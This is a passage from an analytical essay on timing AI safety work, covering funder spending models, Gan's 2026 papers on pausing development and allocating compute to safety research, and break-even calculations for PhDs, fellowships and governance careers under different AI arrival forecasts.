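In some cases, the funder in the model prepares for transformative AI to arrive earlier or later than the median forecast. In one case, the median is 2030 but the funder saves for later dates. The chance of success would be only 0.1% this year but rises steeply at a level reachable within a few decades, other catastrophes are unlikely, and research can largely replace influence. In another case, the median is 2050, research can't easily replace influence, and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. The funder then spends heavily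 at once because it could not afford the influence later.

### A warning before arrival

The main results assume that AI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows the arrival date and can spend some of its remaining money. Spending 10% of the remaining money over a six-month warning raised the measure of success by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The warning also increased spending beforehand, which they had not expected. In a note on the random-input version, Cook assumes the opposite, that removing the warning would raise the recommended spending rate.

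The size of these gains is unreliable because of a flaw in the equations. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 during it, with no conversion factor between the two. Recording money in dollars instead of millions of dollars would therefore make research during the warning 32 times less productive relative to earlier research. The schedules without a warning don't have this problem.

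The low exponent is plausible. Cook expected only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, to have the access needed for useful research at that stage. In his estimates, doubling the research done beforehand also makes research during the warning 23% more productive, so a warning is more valuable to a field that has already prepared.

### How fast research and influence lose value

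In the model, influence decays at 25% a year, halving in about 2.8 years, because the company a funder has influence over may fall behind or new companies may dilute that influence. Research decays at 3% a year and takes 23 years to halve. After ten years, 74% of the research remains, compared with 8% of the influence.

If the arrival date of transformative AI were known, gaining influence later would be better than gaining it earlier. Cook estimates that a dollar bought about 8% less influence each year between 2017 and 2022. Even so, a dollar spent one year closer to a known date would leave 18% more influence on that date.

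This advantage disappears if the date is unknown and the hazard is constant. The expected wait is then the same whenever the funder gains the influence, so the same share decays on average. Decay favours later work only if the hazard is rising, because the expected wait then gets shorter. Under Todd's hazard of 2% for ten years and 7% afterwards, influence gained ten years from now is worth about twice as much as influence gained today, even after allowing for the chance that AI comes first, while research is worth about the same at both dates.

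Under a rising hazard, the parameters don't support a sharp contrast between alignment research that should start now and governance work that should wait. To choose the decay rate for research, Cook asked how much current research on language models would still be useful if AI arrived in 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. He spread that loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. The corrected half-life is between 4 and 16 years, shorter than the 23 he used, although more general research may stay useful for longer. With a half-life of seven years and the same rising hazard, research done ten years from now is worth about 40% more than research done today.

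The figure for influence combines things that last for very different lengths of time, and Cook's range for the half-life of influence runs from under three months to nearly five years. Access to an official ends when she changes jobs, while a statute stays in force until someone repeals it. An adviser's knowledge of how a ministry works also outlasts most of her contacts there. People whose governance careers produce laws and expertise therefore have less reason to wait than people whose careers depend on access.

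### A simpler model with slower spending

In an earlier model, from 2021, the optimal spending rates are much lower. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If AI arrives before enough research is done, everyone dies; otherwise, the funder's benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the money left.

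In the model, if the median arrival date for transformative AI is around 2050, spending is zero while arrival within the decade is very unlikely. It rises to about 3% of capital a year as the median approaches and falls again once the median has passed. If the median is 100 years away, spending is zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, spending is only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1–2% a year after that if transformative AI still hasn't arrived.

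Spending rises and then falls largely because the forecast is a skewed distribution whose hazard does the same. Spending rates are low because the funder values leftover money. In a draft where the funder only minimised the chance of extinction, it spent far more, and under some conditions spent everything in a single decade. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the funder loses little by waiting for the dangerous decade. Cook and Corlouer assume diminishing returns, which removes that option and is more realistic for a field that has to train its researchers.

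### Newer models of the final stretch

Two economics papers from 2026 study the period that the older models treat as a single moment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and the hazard, which is the monthly chance that people lose control of AI, grows as AI becomes more capable.

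Gan asks when the company should pause development to do safety research. A month's pause is worth taking if

knowledge gained × danger still ahead > danger of standing still for a month

At the start, a month of research at the usual rate cuts all later danger by about 8.6%. That later danger totals 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and pausing development for a month adds only 0.002. A month's pause therefore lowers the total by about 0.117. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is much more dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

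Gan then tests Ord's reasons for waiting in a scenario that favors them, a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, starting at once is still best. If half of early knowledge stops applying to later models, waiting two months gains almost nothing. When both are true, it is best to start about nine months in, but the chance of catastrophe is then only three percentage points lower, falling to 27% instead of 30%.

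That result depends on judgments Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project. The model assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares safety research with serving customers over the same 18 months. The ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall by at least 10% a month while a company is free to adjust both. Reversing this fall would require safety research to become more than three times as productive over the period. Part of the fall comes from assuming that safety progress depends on the share of computing power that safety research receives. If progress depends instead on the amount, growth in computing power gives less reason to do safety work early.

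Gan's papers favour early work more strongly than the 2021 model because danger builds up at every step. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in the other 17. In the older models, preparedness matters only on the day AI arrives, so a funder who is ready just in time does as well as one who was ready years earlier.

### What carries over from money to people

A funder who spends nothing this year has more to spend next year, but a researcher can't save this year's time for later. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) includes both capital and labour. In the model, unspent capital earns a return, while labour left alone shrinks as people leave or die.

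Their main results apply to a "patient" movement. With logarithmic returns, a movement is patient if its yearly discount rate, including the risk of catastrophe, is below the return on investment minus the growth of labour productivity. With a return of 8.5% and productivity growth of 2%, the limit is 6.5%. If AI's arrival ends the value of later work, the discount rate should also include the hazard of that arrival. Ord's hazard reaches 6.5% in the early 2030s and the Metaculus hazard is well above it, so the model's recommendations for the very long run don't suit most people who expect AI this century. The conclusion that earning money to donate loses value relative to direct work as a movement's money outgrows its labour fits the present better.

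Training and recruiting are the closest a field can come to saving labour. Spending part of a working year on training raises a researcher's output in later years, but that extra output can't all be used at once. If a warning comes, a funder can spend a fifth of its capital in months, while a trained researcher can still do only one researcher's work. The field also loses the benefit of the training if she leaves.

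Recruiting can return far more than a financial investment. Suppose a year of field-building adds 0.4 of a worker who stays until AI arrives. If the arrival date is known, field-building produces more total work than direct work until 2.5 years before that date. Under a constant annual hazard h, the average wait is about 1/h years, so field-building produces more at any hazard below roughly 40% a year. Taken literally, this result implies that everyone in the field should recruit and nobody should do research until shortly before AI arrives. Adapting the 2021 model to labour gives a similar result. With 20% growth from field-building and a median arrival date of 2050, the whole field recruits until 2050.

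Diminishing returns rule this out. New people need mentors and real projects, and Ord doubted that a movement could survive for long on abstract discussion. *Movement building and investing to give later* adds that some people join a cause only through slow contact with people already in it, and that money can't convert them. If so, the field has to build those relationships steadily, because a funder can't save its money and buy them quickly later.

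Cook and Corlouer's second model comes closer to describing labour. Its stock includes people, skills and trust, and grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Direct work uses up some of the stock and loses half its value in about 1.4 years. If the median date for transformative AI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up to about 3% of the stock a year. If the median is 2030, it uses 5–10%. The assumption that direct work uses up the stock fits asking policymakers for favours, which can exhaust their goodwill, but it fits research poorly, since researchers are still there when a project ends and have usually learned from it. The model therefore overstates how much research depletes the stock.

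Diminishing returns within a year, decay and the S-shaped curve all apply to labour as well as money, but the spending percentages apply only to money. Spending 30% of capital a year doesn't mean 30% of workers should do direct work, because the unspent money earns interest, while the other workers still need something to do.

### Guessed inputs, outside research and fixed dates

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook estimated them himself and says he spent "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes only that long. The starting $4 billion was a share of $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Since then, other funders have greatly increased their giving. The solver can also miss the best schedule, because the equations have no exact solution.

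Cook and Corlouer consider the omission of outside research the biggest weakness in their analysis, especially if transformative AI arrives late. In 2022 it was easier to picture one community funding the whole field, but most safety papers now seem to come from outside that community. Outside research can make the community's work more or less valuable, depending on how far it moves the field along the S-shaped curve relating preparedness to the chance of success. If outsiders raise that chance from 10% to 50%, one more unit of preparedness is worth 2.8 times as much as before. The unit is worth about half as much as before if they raise the chance from 10% to 95%.

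The model also has only one funder, which is a simplification. When several funders share a goal, each can hold back and let the others pay, or spend early to influence what the others do later. The best schedule for one funder therefore depends on how the others respond, which the model leaves out.

All the models of philanthropic spending in this section take the arrival date of transformative AI as given. Cook and Corlouer thought this assumption mattered little if the date was early, because safety funders could hardly delay it, but could matter more if the date was late. The assumption fails for a government or a leading AI company. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research finishes 4.1 months later. The delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to existing models.

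In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats the date of superintelligence as a choice. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and considers only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because people also die during the wait. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk and could reasonably put far more of the field's effort into buying time.

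## Training first or contributing now

A graduate with an offer from a safety research group can work out how much training must improve her later work to be worth the time. She needs estimates of how likely transformative AI is to arrive over time, how fast the field will grow, how much its tools will improve, and how her own output will change with experience.

### The combined rule

With hazard h, crowding c and tool growth a, the delay-cost rule is

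D ≈ value-weighted average of (h + c − a) + the final year's share

Suppose the three rates never change and she never retires, so there is no final-year share. With a hazard of 12%, crowding of 14% and tool growth of 10%, the net rate is 16% a year. If the rates compound continuously, five years of pure training must multiply her later output by e^(0.16 × 5), or about 2.2, to match contributing now. If they are yearly percentages, as in the earlier tables, each year of delay leaves 0.88 × 0.86 × 1.10, or 83%, of the value. Five years leave 40%, so the training must multiply her output by 2.5. At a net rate of 8%, either method gives about 1.5.

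When the rates change over time, she has to compare two whole careers. Let V be the expected value of a career that starts now, V(n) the value of the same career started n years later with the same retirement date, and U the value of whatever she produces during the training. The training breaks even if it multiplies her later output by

(V − U) / V(n)

The break-even gain is this number minus 1. Anyone who gives early arrival extra leverage should use the effective hazard instead of h, and leave out crowding if the leverage already reflects neglectedness.

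### Three careers with the same median

The cases below use three hazards, each with a 50% chance of arrival within ten years:

- constant: 6.7% a year
- rising: 3.3% a year for five years, then 10%
- rising then falling: 3.3% for five years, 10% for the next five, then 3.3% again

Until year 10, crowding lowers the value of work by 5% a year more than better tools raise it. After that, the two effects cancel out. Each career lasts 40 years. The researcher's output grows by 30% a year until it reaches ten times its starting level. The governance worker's output triples every five years, following Levin's promotions, and reaches 81 times its starting level in year 21.

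The table gives the break-even gain for each choice.

| Choice | Constant | Rising | Rising then falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year research fellowship, as pure training | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Five-year PhD, as pure delay | 54% | 80% | 38% |
| Five-year PhD with half a junior's output and three years' worth of experience | 19% | 27% | 14% |
| Five-year PhD with half a junior's output and five years' worth of experience | 6% | 9% | 5% |
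| Two-year master's before a governance career | 20% | 27% | 14% |

To be worthwhile, training has to provide about twice as much benefit under the rising hazard as under the one that rises and then falls, although the two hazards are identical for the first ten years. Most of a researcher's expected value comes from year 10 onwards, when the rising hazard is 10% and the other is 3.3%. A forecast that stops at the median therefore omits the years that matter most to this choice.

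The value of the fellowship depends most on what would happen without it. The required gain is small under all three hazards, and the fellowship can provide it even if it teaches her nothing. Raising her chance of getting a safety job from 50% to 57% is enough if she would have no impact without such a job. If she already has a good offer, the gain has to come from making her better at the work.

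The value of the PhD depends mainly on how much research experience it provides. Under the constant hazard, the required gain falls from 54% to 6% if the student learns as much as she would in a job and produces half as much. Changing the shape of the hazard has a smaller effect, and crowding has a smaller effect still. Without crowding, the required gain would be 48% instead of 54%.

In the governance career, the years spent working up to senior roles are a kind of training. Under the constant hazard, 74% of the career's expected value comes from the top level, which takes 20 years to reach, and there is a 25% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. Even so, a job with steady output from the first year would have to achieve 19 times as much each year as a policy novice to match this career. The multiple is 12 under the rising hazard and 26 under the hazard that rises and then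 falls.

Those numbers apply only if she gets every promotion. If she has a one-in-five chance of getting them all and otherwise stays at the first level, the 19 drops to 4.5 and the 12 to 3.2. Her chance of promotion therefore matters more than the shape of the hazard. It also affects the case for the master's degree. If the degree lets her skip the first five-year level, it puts her three years ahead and is worth doing even if she learns nothing from it.

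If the hazard were a constant 31% a year, the low end of what Lifland and his colleagues expect before 2028, a one-year fellowship would have to raise later output by 45% even without crowding, and a PhD that was pure delay would have to multiply it by 6.4. The PhD with five years' worth of experience would still need a gain of 65%. The governance career would be no better than a job with steady output at 1.6 times a novice's level. These figures assume that the hazard stays at 31% until transformative AI arrives, which few people would still believe if it had not arrived by the mid-2030s.

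### The 2023 debate about PhDs

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, estimated in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023) that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, which he meant as a pessimistic case. He thought a person's suitability for a particular PhD could easily matter more than the delay. Supervisors differ in how much direction and support they give, research groups differ in how closely people work together, and some students find the work isolating whatever the topic.

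He also rejected the idea that a PhD student does no useful work for several years. A PhD is closer to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American one may consist largely of classes. His examples of useful work were Alex Turner's thesis and an influential paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. A student who took a job instead would also spend her first years learning the basics.

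Tristan Cook, co-author of the previous year's spending model, accepted that fit matters and that nobody should plan around a median. But he thought Lawsen had not supported the claim in the title. Most forecasts had moved earlier in the preceding few years, so the best number of PhD students had probably fallen. Cook suggested treating this as a higher bar for personal fit. He worried that telling people not to factor in timelines too much would push some of them into PhDs they should not do.

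Lawsen replied that they disagreed somewhat about how much the best number had changed. He objected more to deciding what share of a community should do each thing and then allocating people to match, which he thought was usually a bad way to assign talent.

Cook's point also applies without a central planner, though. Suppose that a five-year PhD multiplies people's later output by anything from one half to four, depending on fit, with each doubling in that range equally likely. If people contribute nothing during the PhD and the hazard of transformative AI is constant, the PhD must multiply later output by 2^(5/M) to break even, where M is the median number of years until transformative AI. Each person can decide for herself by comparing the multiplier she expects with this threshold.

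| Median arrival | Gain the PhD must produce | Share of candidates who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 15% | 60% |
| 20 years | 19% | 58% |
| 10 years | 41% | 50% |
| 5 years | 100% | 33% |

In this example, fit determines whether most people should do a PhD at any of these medians, as Lawsen said. But the share who should do one falls with earlier medians, as Cook said, from about half of the candidates with Ord's median of 2038 to about a quarter with the Metaculus median of November 2030.

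The table also supports a distinction Todd drew in the same discussion. He agreed that moving one's median from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the decision, but thought the chance of arrival within ten years could affect it a good deal. If someone gave equal weight to arrival within ten years, a medium wait and a long wait, he thought it might be best to put about 70% of people's effort into the first scenario and 15% into each of the others. Some people would still build skills for the long run, but fewer than usual.

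Lawsen's best argument, made in his answer to Todd, was that a PhD looks more like removing the most junior years of a career than delaying every year of it. If the student finishes with as much experience as someone who spent those years in a job, she has given up only a junior's output. In the researcher's case above, a gain of 10–18% would make up for five years of producing nothing.

A PhD may not provide that much experience, as some of Lawsen's own caveats suggest. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably come from scaled-up versions of today's best systems, and university researchers have less access to those systems than company researchers do. The student also might not find a supervisor who lets her work on safety. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* adds that feedback is slow, because a project can take years and a student may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't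 an expert on her topic. A company or non-profit usually offers more frequent feedback, though the quality of the mentor matters most. The middle PhD row of the first table counts five years of study as three years of experience, which seems a reasonable starting guess for someone who hasn't yet spoken to a supervisor's former students.

Some careers also offer no quicker route. A would-be professor who skips the PhD has to choose a different career, so calculations about delaying the same career do not apply. According to 80,000 Hours' 2023 career guide *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of people who lead research projects have PhDs, while many engineers who contribute to the research do not. People can also become research leads by starting as contributors, and at some large AI companies the boundary between the two roles is blurred. Lawsen thought it was more clearly a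 mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one could go straight into the job.

Preparing for a PhD also takes time. 80,000 Hours says a place in a leading machine-learning programme usually requires publications, and applicants may need to spend a year or two as research assistants to get them. Someone who became a research assistant at the end of 2026 and then studied for five years would finish in 2032 or 2033. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, AI could transform society by the end of the 2030s. The guide's advice to worry more about fit than about delay is easier to defend on that forecast than on the forecasts from Lifland's group.

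One researcher in the discussion had skipped a PhD a few years earlier, largely because industry paid better. He missed out on academic contacts and credibility, and had to take more initiative to learn rigorous methods. But he could choose to learn only the skills he thought useful for alignment, and he considered the trade worthwhile.

### Weighing several arrival dates

Kidd (2023) proposed a way to compare plans in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He was responding to people who became convinced that AI would arrive soon and dropped everything for work they didn't yet have the skills to do well. He asked them to write down the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were sure of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They should then multiply each plan's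 impact by the chance of its date and choose the plan with the largest result, which mathematicians call the "argmax".

Taken literally, this counts each plan's impact only if transformative AI arrives on the date the plan was designed for. Suppose a graduate thinks there is a 30% chance it arrives in 2028, a 40% chance in 2032 and a 30% chance in 2042, and estimates the impact of three plans as follows.

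| Plan | 2028 | 2032 | 2042 | Kidd's score | Expected impact over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Fellowship, then work | 1 | 7 | 10 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| PhD, then work | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The PhD ranks highest on Kidd's score but has the lowest expected impact of the three plans. The fellowship has the highest because it is useful on more than one date. Kidd suggested blending the plans, mainly as an option for people who dislike risk, but in this example someone who cares only about the average result should also choose the fellowship. Filling in every cell takes a few minutes longer and avoids ranking the weakest plan first.

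Readers of the post objected to the estimates people put into it. One thought newcomers overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute. This reader noted that a few people, mostly with a background in machine learning, had done useful work within their first year, and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Another often heard aspiring researchers say they would have no impact if AI came soon, so they would do a PhD. He thought they had overlooked other work they could do quickly, such as governance or outreach. Underestimating the first column this way makes long training look better than it is.

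### Changing plans when forecasts change

A student who learns that AI is coming sooner than she thought can leave her PhD. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, and 80,000 Hours gives the same reason for not treating a PhD as a fixed commitment. In a 2024 survey by the MATS fellowship, one alumnus reported planning to pause a PhD indefinitely and join an alignment team at Anthropic. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises doctoral students to accept a good offer from a lab, and says that starting a PhD without finishing it is sometimes worthwhile.

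Lawsen saw a problem with relying on this. A student whose forecast moves later still has time to respond, but if it moves earlier because AI has just arrived, it is too late for her to act on the news. He thought this was a reason to act as though AI would come soon.

To calculate the difference a warning makes, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI arrives in exactly four years and a 60% chance that it arrives in exactly 20. A researcher produces one unit of work a year without a PhD and 1.5 units a year after one. The PhD takes five years, during which she produces nothing.

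| Plan | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Work throughout | 13.6 |
| Work for four years, then do a PhD if AI has not arrived | 13.9 |
| PhD first, with no warning of early arrival | 13.5 |
| PhD first, leaving after two years if a warning comes | 14.3 |

Starting with the PhD is the worst plan if there is no warning, ties with working first if the warning comes one year before AI arrives, and is the best plan if it comes two years before. A student who needs six months to find a job and learn it would lose half of a one-year warning. The option to leave the PhD is therefore valuable mainly to someone who already has the skills and contacts to start work quickly, and who expects evidence such as METR's measurements to show that arrival is close.

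Working first also keeps the option of a PhD open. *Should you do a PhD?* says that people can generally delay one as long as they like without much harm to their careers, except perhaps in mathematics. Its author also thinks, without much confidence, that it is hard to get a second chance after dropping out. If so, a false alarm does much more harm to a student who drops out because of it than to a worker who postpones a PhD.

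Carrying out a plan can also produce the evidence needed to revise it. One reader of Kidd's post noted that someone certain when transformative AI will arrive will see no value in learning more about dates, or about how well she would do in scenarios she has ruled out. Revisiting a plan every year achieves little if the planner has learned nothing new from the year's work. An internship or a short research project shows her within months whether she is good at research, and that may change her estimate of a PhD's value far more than a new forecast would.

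It is harder to say how long to keep exploring. Another reader applied a mathematical rule for choosing among candidates who appear one at a time, which is to spend the first 37% of the search only looking. His median date was 15 years away, so the rule allowed him five or six years of exploration. He had about three years left if he counted his time as a software engineer as exploration, and less than one if he also counted his computer science degree. But the rule assumes that the length of the search is known and that only the best choice has any value, and neither is true of a career.

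### What training programmes achieve

Most evidence on short programmes comes from surveys of the people who took them. In the 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni replied, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a forum post.

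The respondents' answers about what the programme changed are more useful than whether they were in the field afterwards, since they might have been there without it. 78% said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. 10% said it brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Under the hazards used above, a researcher who spends three months on a fellowship loses about 2–3% of her later output. If the fellowship brings her whole career forward by six months, she gains twice the time she spent on it, but bringing one paper forward by six months is worth much less.

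A few alumni described drawbacks. Two thought they would have become better engineers without the fellowship, one because he would have stayed in a machine-learning job with harder technical problems. Another said the fellowship had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor, and one felt out of place in the field afterwards.

*MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* reports that 61% of scholars who stayed for an extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. These scholars had done well enough to continue, so we would expect a high figure even if the extension had little effect.

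MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

A fellowship benefits the field if it improves the fellow's research skills. If it only gives her a credential that helps her get a job another capable applicant would have taken, she gains far more than the field does. A reference may still help the field, because organisations are short of people who need little supervision and it could let them find such people sooner. The surveys can't separate these effects.

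The widest data come from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers the online profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, although Clay judged this quickly, without a formal definition, and considers it only a rough indication. The data also leave out people who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% went on to another fellowship, including 20% of ERA fellows, 7% of MATS fellows and none from the two smallest programmes. Anyone who takes a second fellowship spends longer in training than one programme's advertised length, so their break-even gain depends on the total time.

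Nobody has yet measured what the same people would have done without the fellowships, which Clay calls the most valuable question the data might help answer. This gap matters a great deal because the fellowships are so selective. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme, and people who can win one of those places would often have found another way into the field. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the fellowships' effect. MATS could attempt this because about 600 applicants in its largest research track reached the final stage of selection and were scored on the same scale.

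### Career advice in 2026

Todd's recent advice puts more weight on short training than on long degrees. In May 2026 he described three scenarios for career planning to 80,000 Hours. In the earliest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and more general AI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the last, the current approach stops producing gains and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Building skills and exploring are more valuable the later transformative AI arrives. He thought most people shouldn't act as though only the next three years mattered, but that the case for urgency was stronger than it had been ten years earlier.

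*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) describes a route into the field that takes months. Newcomers start with a short course on the main risks and the organisations working on them. They then choose a broad type of work, such as policy, operations or research, and ask people at the organisations they would like to join what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. They apply widely, to jobs as well as fellowships, and complete a project to show employers.

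By applying first, she can find out whether she needs the training at all, an advantage the break-even calculation leaves out. If an organisation would hire her now, a fellowship has to improve her work enough to make up for the time it takes. If nobody would, she loses little direct impact by training. A few rejections are only weak evidence that nobody would hire her, however, because many of these jobs attract a great many applicants for each place, according to Todd.

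Todd advises people who get no offers to spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another field, and then look again. For someone aiming at a governance career, two years elsewhere would need to raise later output by 14–27%, like the master's degree in the table, if none of the experience carried over, but it often does. He gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student who worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.
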